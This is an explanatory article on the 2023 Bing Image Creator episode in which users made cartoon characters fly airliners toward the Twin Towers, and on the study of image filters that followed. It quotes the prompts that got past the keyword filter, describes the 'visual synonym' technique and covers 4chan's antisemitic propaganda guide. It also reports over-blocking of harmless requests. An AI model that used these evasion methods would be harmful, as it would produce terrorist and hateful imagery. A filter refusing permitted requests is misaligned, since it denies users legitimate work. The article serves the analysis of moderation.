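# The Bing Image Creator pictures of cartoon characters flying planes into the Twin Towers (October 2023)

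## What users made and what reporters found

In the first days of October 2023, people used Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's free web tool, to make pictures of cartoon and video-game characters flying airliners toward the Twin Towers of the World Trade Center in New York. Al-Qaeda hijackers had brought down the towers that way on 11 September 2001, in attacks that killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers. Microsoft's rules forbade pictures of terrorism, and the tool rejected the obvious names for the event. Users got around this by describing the scene without naming it.

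Bing Image Creator runs on a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Microsoft opened the tool on 21 March 2023. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, *Create images with your words* (2023), the tool would block a prompt and warn the user when it detected that the prompt could produce a harmful picture. The tool therefore had a content filter, an automatic check that refuses a prompt or withholds a picture, from the start.

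On Friday 29 September, Bing executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that DALL-E 3, OpenAI's newest text-to-image model, was rolling out across Bing and should reach everyone by eight that evening, Pacific time. Neowin's *Bing Image Creator officially supports DALL-E 3* reproduced the post. The new model was free to use and followed detailed prompts more closely than its predecessors. Microsoft's *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!* reported that Bing Image Creator had produced more than a billion pictures since March.

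Microsoft's content policy for the tool is broad. The version online in March 2026 prohibits content that "depicts an act of terrorism", as well as graphic violence, gore and hate speech. At least part of the terrorism clause was in force in October 2023, because the investigative journalism group Bellingcat quoted it that week in *The Folly of DALL-E*. Samantha Cole, whose 404 Media article *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11* made the pictures news, wrote that the tool did not allow real people either. The policy has no clause on real people. The tool drew SpongeBob on request, but in late September it refused the names Donald Trump and Joe Biden, as 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported.

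### From Tom and Jerry to Evangelion

The earliest known example is a picture of Tom and Jerry that the user @animeserbia posted on Twitter on 30 September, a day after the rollout. *Bing AI Characters Doing 9/11* (2023), an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, reports that it received more than 4,200 retweets and 66,000 likes in its first days. The entry describes the cat and mouse as flying planes on 9/11, but the prompt, legible in the screenshot, was for the pair "stopping the attackers on 9/11 by storming the cockpit of the airplane". The encyclopedia's editors seem to have mistaken the rescuers for the hijackers.

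That prompt is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the affair, because it contains "9/11", and by 4 October reporters were listing "9/11" among the phrases the tool refused. A second picture makes it less likely that the screenshot was doctored. It shows Spider-Man, and its prompt has the same wording with the hero swapped. Microsoft attached a record of date and origin to every picture the tool made, and this one gives the time of creation as 11:21 a.m. on 30 September. Perhaps Microsoft began to block the phrase between 30 September and 4 October, or perhaps the filter treated the phrase differently inside a sentence about stopping an attack. The two pictures don't show which explanation is right or when the block on "9/11" began.

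On 3 October the user @TolstoyBB posted a picture of Shinji and Asuka, the teenage pilots of the Japanese animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, at the controls of a plane heading for the towers. The caption was "Thank you, Microsoft Bing." The post drew about 5,000 likes in two days, far fewer than the Tom and Jerry picture, but it started a contest in the replies. One user answered with Lego pilots. Another asked the tool for the brothers from *Fullmetal Alchemist*, smiling over their shoulders in the cockpit of a jet above lower Manhattan, with "WTC tower 2 burning in view". The picture dates from 4 October, when the tool was refusing "World Trade Center" in full but evidently accepted the abbreviation.

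The 9/11 pictures were one fad among several. Know Your Meme's *Bing Image Creator* describes a series of pictures of monstrous pit bulls menacing toddlers that started on the anonymous message board 4chan on 30 September. One of them, showing a vending machine dispensing babies to a dog, got 5,400 likes on X in a day, slightly more than the Evangelion pilots got in two days.

The video-game site Kotaku wrote on 4 October that users had been making the 9/11 pictures "in recent weeks", but all the traceable ones date from within five days of DALL-E 3's general release. Older pictures may still turn up, because Bing Image Creator had existed since March.

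### What Cole tried

Cole saw the Evangelion post and tried to make similar pictures. Her article was online by the afternoon of 4 October, London time, and opens by saying she had made "a bunch" of them. She got pictures of Kirby (the round pink hero of Nintendo's games), Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob SquarePants. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft’s Bing AI creates images of Mickey, Kirby and more*, which repeated her findings, adds the Evangelion pilots and Walter White, the chemistry teacher who makes drugs in *Breaking Bad*.

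Know Your Meme lists "World Trade Center", "twin towers" and "9/11" as the refused phrases, while Kotaku and MobileSyrup list "terrorism" instead of "World Trade Center". Any of these lists may be incomplete. The caption to Cole's lead picture gives the prompt that worked, which doesn't mention an attack, a date or a city: "spongebob sitting in the cockpit of a plane, flying toward two tall skyscrapers".

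MobileSyrup stressed that the model based the buildings on the Twin Towers even though Cole had not specified New York. Kotaku's version of the Kirby prompt included "in New York City", which would make the result much less striking, but Cole's caption supports MobileSyrup's account. Kotaku also said that the pictures had nothing to do with 9/11 as such and showed only Kirby approaching generic skyscrapers, with viewers filling in the rest. A few lines earlier, the same article had said that the buildings appeared to be the Twin Towers.

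Whether the pictures showed the actual towers matters for filtering. If the model drew them from a prompt that named neither the towers nor their city, a filter that examined pictures had something to detect. If the buildings were generic, viewers supplied the reference to 9/11 themselves, and such a filter had much less to detect. Reporters at other outlets mostly saw the towers. The Verge's *Bing’s AI image generator tries to block ‘twin towers’ prompts* (2023) says that some of the site's writers made a picture of Nintendo's Mario flying a plane with the Twin Towers outside the cockpit, before Microsoft apparently tightened the filter. These reporters were looking for the towers, though, and two tall buildings side by side can pass for them without being very exact.

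The Verge's picture of Mario shows that Cole's result was not limited to one account or one afternoon. 404 Media's *SpongeBob, AI, and a Crisis Among Ticket Resellers*, the notes to a podcast episode about the story, says that Microsoft's own policies should have made such pictures impossible. That seems right for SpongeBob flying a plane toward the towers, since the policy covers any depiction of a terrorist act and makes no exception for comedy. It is less clear whether a picture of Tom and Jerry overpowering the hijackers broke the rules.

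### Joke or harm

People had been joking about the attacks for 22 years. The researcher Bill Ellis found American jokes about them from the day after. Many people who shared the Bing pictures saw them as more of the same, with more polished images. The Mary Sue's *Whoops, AI Is Making Images of Spongebob Squarepants Committing 9/11* called them "arguably hilarious", described 9/11 jokes as part of how Americans heal, and included a joke about why a sponge in an airliner had not dried out. It also called it "kind of scary" that anyone could now make and copy such things so easily.

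On the day Cole's article appeared, the writer and technologist Ben Werdmuller linked to it with a two-sentence comment. Werdmuller (2023), in *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*, pointed out that a person could draw the same picture in Photoshop, but he suspected that a few brands would object to Microsoft hosting the tool.

Kotaku rejected the Photoshop comparison the same day. It contrasted a fan with some skill and spare time, making a rude Mario for a few laughs on Reddit, with one of the largest companies in the world giving everybody the means to make a picture of Mickey Mouse committing mass murder in seconds. Werdmuller and Kotaku both accept that the picture was always possible, and both think Microsoft's part in making it changes something. Kotaku also claims that ease and scale matter in themselves, whatever the owners of the characters think.

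Later writers on hate imagery have taken up that claim. *Propaganda for Fun*, from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism, says AI-made propaganda differs from older kinds in three ways: it is faster to make, crowds of strangers can produce it together, and it requires almost no artistic training. All three apply to the Kirby pictures too. But they concern quantity, and making more pictures is worse only if the pictures were bad to begin with. The scene has also become easier to produce. In November 2025 reporters asked Google's image tool for Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers and got it without any rewording. The Verge's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* remarked that the Bing loopholes had at least required "a little mental gymnastics".

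MobileSyrup found the pictures appalling, especially because the characters come from children's entertainment. MobileSyrup, Kotaku and The Mary Sue don't cite any survivors, bereaved relatives or other people hurt by the pictures. Scholars disagree about 9/11 humor in general. McEntee interviewed two of them for *How 9/11 Became a Joke* (2026). Sarah Senk, who has taught a university course on 9/11 in cultural memory, regards such jokes as an attempt at catharsis. Jamie Cohen, a media scholar, said that turning tragedy into memes "desensitizes us to any kind of ongoing horror". Neither was talking about the Bing pictures, and the article offers no measurements to support either view.

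### The 4chan campaign

The case for harm became much stronger on 5 October, when 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* reported that 4chan users were organizing a propaganda drive with the same tool. Their thread linked to an illustrated guide with instructions to generate pictures, add captions that made them look like political campaign material, and post them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. The first picture in the guide, apparently made by the method Cole had described the day before, showed the cockpit scene again with an Orthodox Jew in place of SpongeBob. It illustrated the old conspiracy theory that Jews carried out the attacks.

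The propaganda may not have grown out of the joke. ADL dates the first 4chan threads of this kind to around September 2023, so the campaign may well be older than the Tom and Jerry picture, and nobody has shown where the guide's author got the idea for the scene. The cartoons did circulate on 4chan, where Cauberghs (2023), in *For the Lulz?*, found pictures of SpongeBob flying into the World Trade Center and Mickey Mouse as a concentration camp guard. Cauberghs argued that the people behind such material deliberately use humor to make hate attractive to those whom open hatred would repel. This account of their motives fits the organizers' own slogan, "propaganda for fun", but Cauberghs has no evidence on how viewers responded. The argument also depends on intent, and the *Evangelion* fans who answered @TolstoyBB gave no sign of sharing that intent.

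Bellingcat searched an archive of /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" section of 4chan, and found 254 posts since 1 October that mentioned Image Creator's web address. The count is only an indirect measure of the campaign's size, because it doesn't show how many pictures people made or how many of those were antisemitic, and a single post with a link could open a thread with hundreds of pictures. Media Matters, a group that monitors right-wing media, later counted more than 300 such links, in threads that had drawn at least 100,000 replies, many with an apparent AI picture attached.

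The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate tracked 43 antisemitic pictures from the campaign and found that they had 2.2 million views on X between 5 October and 16 November, The Washington Post reported in December 2023. One of the pictures was a mock film poster with a caricatured Jewish man kicking down the Twin Towers.

The practice continued into 2024. For *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025), Gaba and De Cristofaro gathered about 900 images from April to July 2024 and identified 66 as AI-made, of which 19 (28.8 percent) had antisemitic content. Most of their images came from a Twitter account devoted to 4chan's AI output, so the percentage reflects what one curator chose to repost at least as much as what 4chan users made.

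### Five incidents and two hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public monitor of AI mishaps. Its entry on the pictures, *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters*, gathers seven news articles from 4 to 6 October 2023. Five are labelled "incident" and two "hazard". By the OECD's definitions, an incident has led to actual harm, which includes harm to communities, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm.

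OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models label each article and that the event as a whole takes the most common label. No human panel weighed the seven articles. The labels are inconsistent on the same point that people disagreed about. Two articles on the same subject, published by Softonic on the same day, got opposite labels, one because of harm to communities through hurtful content and the other because no direct harm had been reported. Cole's article counts as an incident because the pictures trivialize a tragedy. The five articles labelled as incidents also include Bellingcat's investigation of antisemitic propaganda, so the entry's classification of the cartoon pictures rests partly on very different material. The five-to-two split is therefore weak evidence that the cartoons hurt anyone.

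The OECD concedes that press reports probably capture only a subset of what goes wrong. Coverage of the Bing pictures is also skewed because people post the prompts that work, and more articles would not correct this. Cole's article and The Verge's Mario picture show that an ordinary user could get past the filter with a simple sentence, but they include no count of failed attempts, by the reporters or anyone else. Microsoft's figure of a billion pictures doesn't help, since it covers every subject and excludes refused prompts. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of refused and successful prompts about the attacks, and no one has published those numbers.

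## What tests of the filters show

People outside Microsoft could not inspect Bing Image Creator's filter, but Bellingcat inferred from trials that it had two stages. A keyword block refused prompts that contained listed words. If a prompt passed, the model generated a picture, and an image check examined it before the user saw it. Testers could tell which stage had stopped a request because a refused prompt produced the message "Content warning" and a withheld picture produced "Unsafe image content detected".

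There is fairly good evidence that the tool checked prompts against a list of banned words. In Bellingcat's tests, it consistently refused prompts containing "Nazi" but often drew specific Nazi military units when they were named. It refused Auschwitz and Dachau but often accepted less famous camps. A filter based on subject matter would have treated these names alike. The results for the less famous names probably varied because of the second stage, which checks the image. A fixed list gives the same result for a prompt every time, but the model draws a new picture on each attempt, so the image check can pass one and block the next.

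### Why the scene passed

For the Kirby picture, the user named the character, put him in a cockpit and pointed the plane at two tall buildings. The tool drew Kirby by name, and the prompt contained none of the refused phrases that reporters listed, so the keyword block did not stop it. A longer list would not have helped much, because ordinary requests often include pilots and skylines.

The model then fills in the buildings. It learned from captioned pictures, and a photograph of an airliner close to two very tall towers is quite likely to be from the September 11 attacks. Nobody has traced the Kirby pictures to training data, so this explanation is a guess, but OpenAI, the model's developer, had seen similar behavior with people. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version sometimes drew real celebrities when prompted only for "a famous pop-star".

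The image check comes last. The picture shows no blood or bodies, and the plane hasn't hit anything yet. The character, the cockpit and the skyline are each harmless on their own. Their combination is offensive, but only a viewer who knows what happened in 2001 will recognize that.

OpenAI's description of one of its own image checks suggests why the technology of the time would struggle with such pictures. The check looked for sexual imagery and had trouble when only a small area of a picture was offensive. OpenAI's engineers pasted sexual images into a fifth of the area of innocent pictures and trained the classifier on the results, so that it learned to examine each region separately. With cleaner data and other changes, this raised the share it caught in a set of 64 hard cases from 1.6 to 78.1 percent. The method helps find small offensive areas, but no region of the Kirby picture is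 offensive by itself. Bing's check may have worked differently, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Bellingcat that Microsoft ran its own safeguards on DALL-E 3.

### Four models compared

Bellingcat gave the same prompts to Bing Image Creator and its rivals Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. One prompt asked for Winnie-the-Pooh as an SS commander visiting a concentration camp, and none of the four refused it. Bing's pictures generally had more swastikas and other explicit Nazi symbols than the others' did, while Midjourney seemed particularly good at keeping them out.

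A second prompt, closer to the Kirby case, described Pooh as a militant standing over a kneeling prisoner in a desert and didn't name any group. Bing Image Creator returned a recognizable Islamic State execution, although in one picture Pooh and the prisoner had swapped roles. When Bellingcat added a snack brand to the prompt, the brand's logo replaced the group's flag and the rest of the scene stayed the same. The rival models struggled to draw the scene. Some of their pictures had nobody kneeling, or a flag that read "Pooh".

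The rival image generators were safer partly because their models muddled complicated requests, which limited the harm a weak filter could do. Bellingcat concluded that moderation at Bing had not kept pace with the new model's abilities. The comparison rests on a few prompts and representative pictures, without counts, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the filters and how much from the models.

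### What OpenAI loosened

Bellingcat also quoted OpenAI's system card as saying that OpenAI had lowered the threshold on its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery, in favor of narrower filters for categories such as hateful imagery. These filters removed pictures from the training data before the model learned from it. OpenAI loosened the broad filters to get more training pictures and to correct a bias, because the old filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. Bellingcat called the change a new approach to moderation, which makes it sound as if OpenAI had decided to refuse fewer requests.

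The change may still have mattered, because a model trained on more violent images can presumably draw more of them. But even under the stricter filters, the model would probably have learned what the Twin Towers looked like, because they were part of the New York skyline for about thirty years and appear in many ordinary photographs.

The card lists other defenses for users' requests, including blocked words, prompt classifiers, automatic prompt rewriting and image checks. Testers had found that they could get past early versions of the system with "visual synonyms", harmless words for something that looks like a forbidden thing, such as red liquid for blood. This weakness is very similar to the one that let the cartoon pictures through. OpenAI concluded that checking the prompt was not enough. The card is dated 3 October 2023, the day before Cole's article. The internal evaluations it describes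 cover demographic bias, sexual imagery and public figures, but not terrorism.

### Harmless prompts, harmful pictures

A public contest was already collecting similar failures while the Bing pictures were spreading. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, which asked people to find prompts that looked safe but produced unsafe pictures. The first round ran from July to October 2023 on DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, all now obsolete. Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. Five trained raters judged each pair, and Quaye and colleagues compared the raters' judgments with the outputs of automatic classifiers.

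The classifiers that checked prompts did badly, passing 69 percent of those that the raters considered unsafe and flagging about one in six of the rest. The classifiers that checked pictures missed 14 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the safe ones. These results don't show that a good image check would have stopped the Kirby pictures, because more than half of the submissions were sexual, and nudity is easier to detect in a picture than a historical allusion. People had also picked the prompts because they defeated the models, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

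The contest's label "unsafe combination of safe concepts" fits the Kirby picture exactly. Participants applied it to 164 submissions, but three or more of the five raters agreed in only one case. The raters used a separate label, for coded language and symbols, much more often than the participants did, so they may have noticed the same trick and labelled it differently. Even so, a classifier can't learn much about harmful combinations from labels on which trained people disagree this much.

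In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model draws a famous character that the prompt doesn't name. They tested 50 characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and used a vision model with 82.5 percent accuracy to decide whether each one appeared. They mainly tested Playground v2.5, an open model, which produced about 60 percent of the characters when the prompt named them and about 48 percent when it gave a 60-word description without the name. Two generic words were enough to produce Mario.

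Five well-chosen keywords worked almost as well as the long description. The most effective were those that appeared most often with the character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures that developers have used to train image models. Words that often accompany a famous thing in captions can apparently make a model draw it even when the prompt doesn't name it, which makes the guess about the towers more plausible. The support is indirect because He and colleagues tested characters, not buildings. The finding is more relevant to the towers than to Kirby because Bing users typed the character's name.

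He and colleagues also tried one of OpenAI's remedies, rewriting the user's prompt in more generic terms. It cut the number of recognizable characters from 30 to 14 out of 50. The rewritten prompts that failed tended to keep more of the keywords that suggest the character. When the researchers also gave the model a list of things to avoid, including the character's name, the number fell to about four. This addition works only if the system has already identified the character the user wants. Some descriptions that didn't name a character also led DALL-E 3 to produce that character, though the evidence is a handful of examples.

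### Can a filter take context into account?

Kotaku argued from the Kirby pictures that AI tools don't understand what they are making or why, and never will, so people will always find ways around the filters. Whether a program can understand anything is partly a philosophical question. But researchers can test a practical version of the claim by checking whether an automated system can recognize harm that comes from combining harmless parts, without also flagging pictures that are fine.

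In 2025 commercial image tools were still poor at much easier distinctions. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested them on 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and 1,785 openly harmful ones. Through OpenAI's interface for programmers, DALL-E 3 refused 18.5 percent of the harmless prompts and returned harmful pictures for about 33 percent of the harmful ones. In a smaller manual sample through ChatGPT, the same model refused 51.7 percent of the harmless prompts and returned harmful pictures for about 18 percent of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had stricter filters. Across the five systems they tested, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898.

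Some of the errors were failures of context in the sense Kotaku meant. In one pair of prompts, a video-game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes was refused, while a realistic version of the scene was accepted. Checking the finished picture did not solve the problem. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on such a check, refused 97 percent of the harmful prompts about violence but also 86.5 percent of the harmless ones.

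*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to testing the Kirby problem. The researchers assembled sets of pictures that are harmless one by one but harmful as a group, such as three photographs that together imply an overdose. They tested commercial moderation services, general-purpose AI models and their own small model, MiShield, on 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones.

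| System | Harmful sets missed | Harmless sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba moderation service | 90% | 5% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 84% | 3% |
| Baidu moderation service | 78% | 3% |
| Tencent moderation service | 70% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% |
| MiShield | 8% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 33% |

The moderation services accept only one picture at a time, so Lv and colleagues joined each set into a single image. That explains part of the services' poor results, since GPT-5.4 also did worse on joined images and missed 41 percent. The scores of the three general-purpose models may be somewhat too high, because the same models helped to label the data. MiShield had an advantage because it was trained on examples of the same kind. Still, the gap between the services and the general-purpose models is too large for these factors to explain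 fully. In 2026 an off-the-shelf model could catch most cases of harm by combination, though the rate of false alarms varied a great deal.

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reported less encouraging results. It tested models on pictures and captions that were harmless separately but harmful together. The models interpreted the picture and the caption correctly but failed to connect them. When the researchers changed the detail that made a pair harmful or harmless, the models' verdicts changed only slightly. A filter with this weakness could identify Kirby, a cockpit and the Twin Towers and still allow the picture.

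People also make mistakes when judging whether AI-made pictures are safe. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), human testers were 89 to 90 percent accurate, compared with 93 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't separate misses from false alarms. The paper also found that judgments often relied more on what the prompt asked for than on what the picture showed, which would be a serious flaw in a filter that has to deal with innocent-sounding prompts.

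Conventional moderation tools detect hateful pictures poorly. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people label 1,500 AI-made pictures and then ran three such tools on them. OpenAI's tool caught 69 percent of the violent pictures but only 4 percent of the hateful ones, and Amazon's Rekognition caught 63 and 7 percent respectively. The 4 percent is a slightly unfair measure, because OpenAI's tool has no category for hateful pictures. Google's ShieldGemma caught 56 percent of the hateful pictures, but more than three quarters of the pictures it flagged as hateful were false alarms. The human labelers also agreed less about hate than about gore.

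### Filters in current products

OpenAI has since moved to filters that use a reasoning model to check both the request and the picture. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) reports how well each check worked. The model made 685 forbidden pictures from 3,112 prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations. The check on the prompt would have caught 77.2 percent of them, the check on the picture 87.3 percent, and the two together 96.1 percent. In a mode that reasons before drawing, the model made forbidden pictures far less often, but the filters caught only 87.5 percent of them, perhaps because the remaining ones were subtler.

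The next version, from September, had a monitor trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in one of the product's two versions, 1.09 percent of provocative prompts led to a forbidden picture on the user's screen, compared with 1.64 percent for its predecessor. That difference could be due to chance. For extremism the rate fell from 2.56 percent to zero, but these percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the improvement amounts to one picture.

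Neither card gives a rate of false refusals, so the low figures could come partly from over-blocking. The grading is a bigger problem for pictures like the one of Kirby. Automatic graders decided which pictures broke the rules, so a scene that neither the grader nor the filter recognized as an attack would be counted as safe.

Kotaku's "never" therefore looks wrong as a practical claim, because some systems now detect a good deal of harm that no single element reveals. Its prediction that people would keep getting unwanted pictures out of these tools has held up better. The clearest example is the picture of Mickey Mouse attacking the Twin Towers that The Verge published on 21 November 2025. It came from the free version of Nano Banana Pro, Google's new image generator, which also drew Donald Duck on the London Underground during the bombings of 7 July 2005 and Pikachu at the Tiananmen Square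 massacre.

The Verge found that Nano Banana Pro recognized the historical events without the reporters naming 9/11 or the Kennedy assassination, and added the dates along the bottom, so missing context doesn't explain these results. The Donald Duck picture included a newspaper reporting the terror attacks. The generator had made the connection that Kotaku thought only humans could make, yet Google's safeguards let the pictures through. Google's rules for the app prohibited violent material, so either the filter failed to use what the generator had evidently learned, or Google had set it to allow such scenes, and the test can't show which.

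Two weeks later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that the same tool produced misinformation just as readily. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, asked it to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, public health and brands, and got pictures for all 30. Google's refusals have been hard for outsiders to measure. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that the earlier Nano Banana had no error code for filtered content, so the study had to count its "unknown" errors as refusals.

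AI pictures of recognizable characters were still appearing in late 2026. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*, published on 3 November, tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini would recreate the monster from the children's book. The test came after the illustrator, Axel Scheffler, had seen AI pictures of the Gruffalo in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest, so at least one generator had already drawn a recognizable version.

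A Google Earth feature produced images that were harmful only because of their setting. The feature let users apply Nano Banana to satellite views. According to the data blog FlowingData, Joseph Cox of 404 Media used it to add skyscrapers to a rural area. Henk van Ess, demonstrating the feature's dangers, made a fake view of a nuclear plant in Iran. FlowingData reports that Google paused the feature a day after releasing it and said that it prevents pictures "on harmful topics". Filtering by topic gives no basis for blocking a skyscraper in a satellite photograph of farmland, because skyscrapers aren't a harmful topic.

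## What Microsoft said and changed

A week before Cole's article appeared, Bing Image Creator was in the news for rejecting too many prompts. On 26 September, a Hacker News forum user noticed that the tool rejected prompts containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius". 404 Media tried both names and got the same result, even for Caesar petting a cat and Marcus Aurelius riding a unicorn. The tool accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own, as well as Caligula, Nero, Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler, but rejected Hitler and Stalin.

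404 Media guessed that the filter might have linked Caesar to a famous painting of his murder, or that a meme about how often men think about the Roman Empire might have prompted enough requests to trigger a defense against abuse. The painting doesn't explain why Marcus Aurelius was blocked. The filter seems to use a list of exact phrases, since it blocks a full name but accepts half of it. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how the two Romans were added.

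Microsoft told 404 Media that it was taking "a measured approach", and that the tool might therefore block prompts that could be harmful "even if not perceived that way". It promised to adjust the filter in response to feedback, but it didn't explain how a picture of Caesar with a cat could be harmful. Users had complained of similar refusals since the launch in March, including for the prompt "American flag" and for pictures of geese. Because Bing was already blocking harmless prompts by mistake before October, a harmless prompt that failed that month is not, on its own, evidence that Microsoft had changed anything.

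### One statement for several problems

When DALL-E 3 launched, Microsoft announced that its moderation system "removes any images that are harmful or inappropriate". After the cartoon pictures spread, Caitlin Roulston, the company's director of communications, told The Verge that it planned to improve its systems. She wrote that some people were using the technology "in ways that were not intended", so Microsoft was putting "a range of guardrails and filters" in place.

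When Bellingcat asked about antisemitic propaganda, Microsoft sent the same sentence about guardrails and another about the large teams working on safety. The statement doesn't mention cartoon characters, the September 11 attacks or any specific change to the filter. The word "implementing" could refer to measures Microsoft had taken months earlier as well as new ones.

The phrase about unintended use is also a little odd. Microsoft didn't intend the result, but Cole used the tool as the company meant it to be used, by typing a plain description to get a picture.

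In a one-sentence reply to Bellingcat, OpenAI said that Microsoft ran its own safeguards, which put responsibility for the filter on Microsoft. OpenAI's published account of its own protections therefore does not reliably describe the ones Bing users faced.

### When the block on "twin towers" began

The Verge reported on 5 October that after some of its writers had made their picture of Mario, one of them contacted Microsoft and then tried to recreate it. This time the tool rejected "twin towers" with a content warning. A colleague who asked only for "the Twin Towers" and "the World Trade Center" got the same response.

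The Verge concluded that Microsoft seemed to have blocked the phrases. Its original headline, which survives in AIPressRoom's copy of the article, was *Bing’s AI image generator apparently blocks prompts about the Twin Towers*. By 6:38 that evening, Eastern time, The Verge had found that a slightly reworded request still produced Mario, the plane and the towers, and it updated the article, whose later headline described the block as a failure.

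On 4 October, Kotaku's summary of 404 Media's story listed "Twin Towers" and "9/11" among the banned phrases. If that was right, the block was at least a day old when The Verge encountered it. This makes it less likely that Microsoft was reacting to a reporter's email, though the order of events suggests it was.

The two accounts may not conflict. The Verge didn't publish the prompt behind its first Mario picture. If its writers described the towers without naming them, as Cole did, their prompt could have worked while the block was in force, and the later refusal would only mean that somebody had typed the blocked words. Microsoft may also have introduced the block unevenly, since people could make pictures through both Bing Chat and Image Creator. Kotaku's list could also be wrong, and Know Your Meme's similar list adds little support because it may well come from the same 404 Media article.

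An existing block seems slightly more likely. A prompt containing "twin towers" that worked one day and failed on a later one would settle the matter, but nobody has published one. Something close to this exists for "9/11", which the tool accepted in the Tom and Jerry prompt of 30 September.

Microsoft would not tell The Verge whether it had recently blocked anything related to the Twin Towers. Other coverage reported a block as fact. By 6 October the news site OnMSFT had run a headline in which Microsoft "halts" the prompts, and the machine-written summary in the OECD's entry presents the block as Microsoft's response to the pictures. Neither cites a confirmation from the company.

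### Cats in cowboy hats

Over the following week, complaints shifted from the tool allowing too much to it blocking too much. PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* collected examples from Reddit, where one user reported losing access after asking for "a cat with a cowboy hat and boots". Another asked for people dancing on a cake and received a picture of a woman in a ballerina dress standing beside one. When the user entered a description of that picture as a prompt, the tool blocked it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* included another example, a request for a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer. The tool's notice stated that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake".

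Most of these reports don't show whether a refusal came from a new restriction or from the old over-blocking, but one gives a rough indication. Jez Corden, managing editor of the site Windows Central, had made cartoonish pictures of a zombie apocalypse in the first week of the new model, and a week later the tool refused such prompts. This change makes it fairly likely that Microsoft had tightened something.

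Microsoft probably tightened more than the list of blocked words. Bing Image Creator's "surprise me" button produced a random picture without a prompt from the user. TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI’s Image Creator* reported that the tool often made such a picture and then withheld it, about a third of the time in Windows Central's trials. The number of trials is unknown, so the fraction could be well off. Still, withholding a picture after making it suggests that the image check was responsible, not the keyword block.

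Microsoft never gave a reason. TechRadar suggested that the company might be reacting to the pictures of Mickey Mouse and 9/11, and PetaPixel stated this as fact. The timing fits, but Microsoft could equally have been reacting to the 4chan propaganda campaign, which 404 Media exposed on 5 October.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who had announced the rollout, came closest to an admission. When a user complained on X that the tool kept detecting unsafe content and had become unusable, he replied on 11 October, "Yes, we received some reports, looking deeper, improving the moderation system," according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*. In another reply, which IBTimes UK quoted without a date, he called the refusals "weird" and said he was checking.

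Parakhin acknowledged a problem with false refusals, but he didn't say what had caused it or promise a looser filter. TweakTown's *Strict censorship of pics is reportedly making Bing Image Creator unusable* nevertheless reported that Microsoft was already relaxing the censorship. Six days later, a user on the Microsoft Learn support forum complained that a prompt had failed after they changed only its colors, from red to blue. "Blue" is unlikely to be a banned word, so the image check is a more likely cause.

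### The price of a stricter filter

Making a filter stricter lets fewer forbidden pictures through but wrongly refuses more harmless requests. The number of wrongful refusals is easy to underestimate because harmless requests are so much more common than forbidden ones.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tool receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them would produce a forbidden picture. On a lenient setting, the filter stops 70 percent of those and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the other 999,000. On a strict setting, it stops 95 percent and wrongly refuses 5 percent.

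| Setting (invented) | Forbidden pictures that get through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 300 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 50 | 49,950 |

The strict setting stops 250 more forbidden pictures but refuses 39,960 more harmless requests, or about 160 for each additional forbidden picture it stops. About 98 percent of the requests it refuses are harmless, even though it allows 95 percent of harmless requests. So even when a strict filter is working fairly well, one would expect a forum to fill with harmless requests it refused, such as those for pictures of cats.

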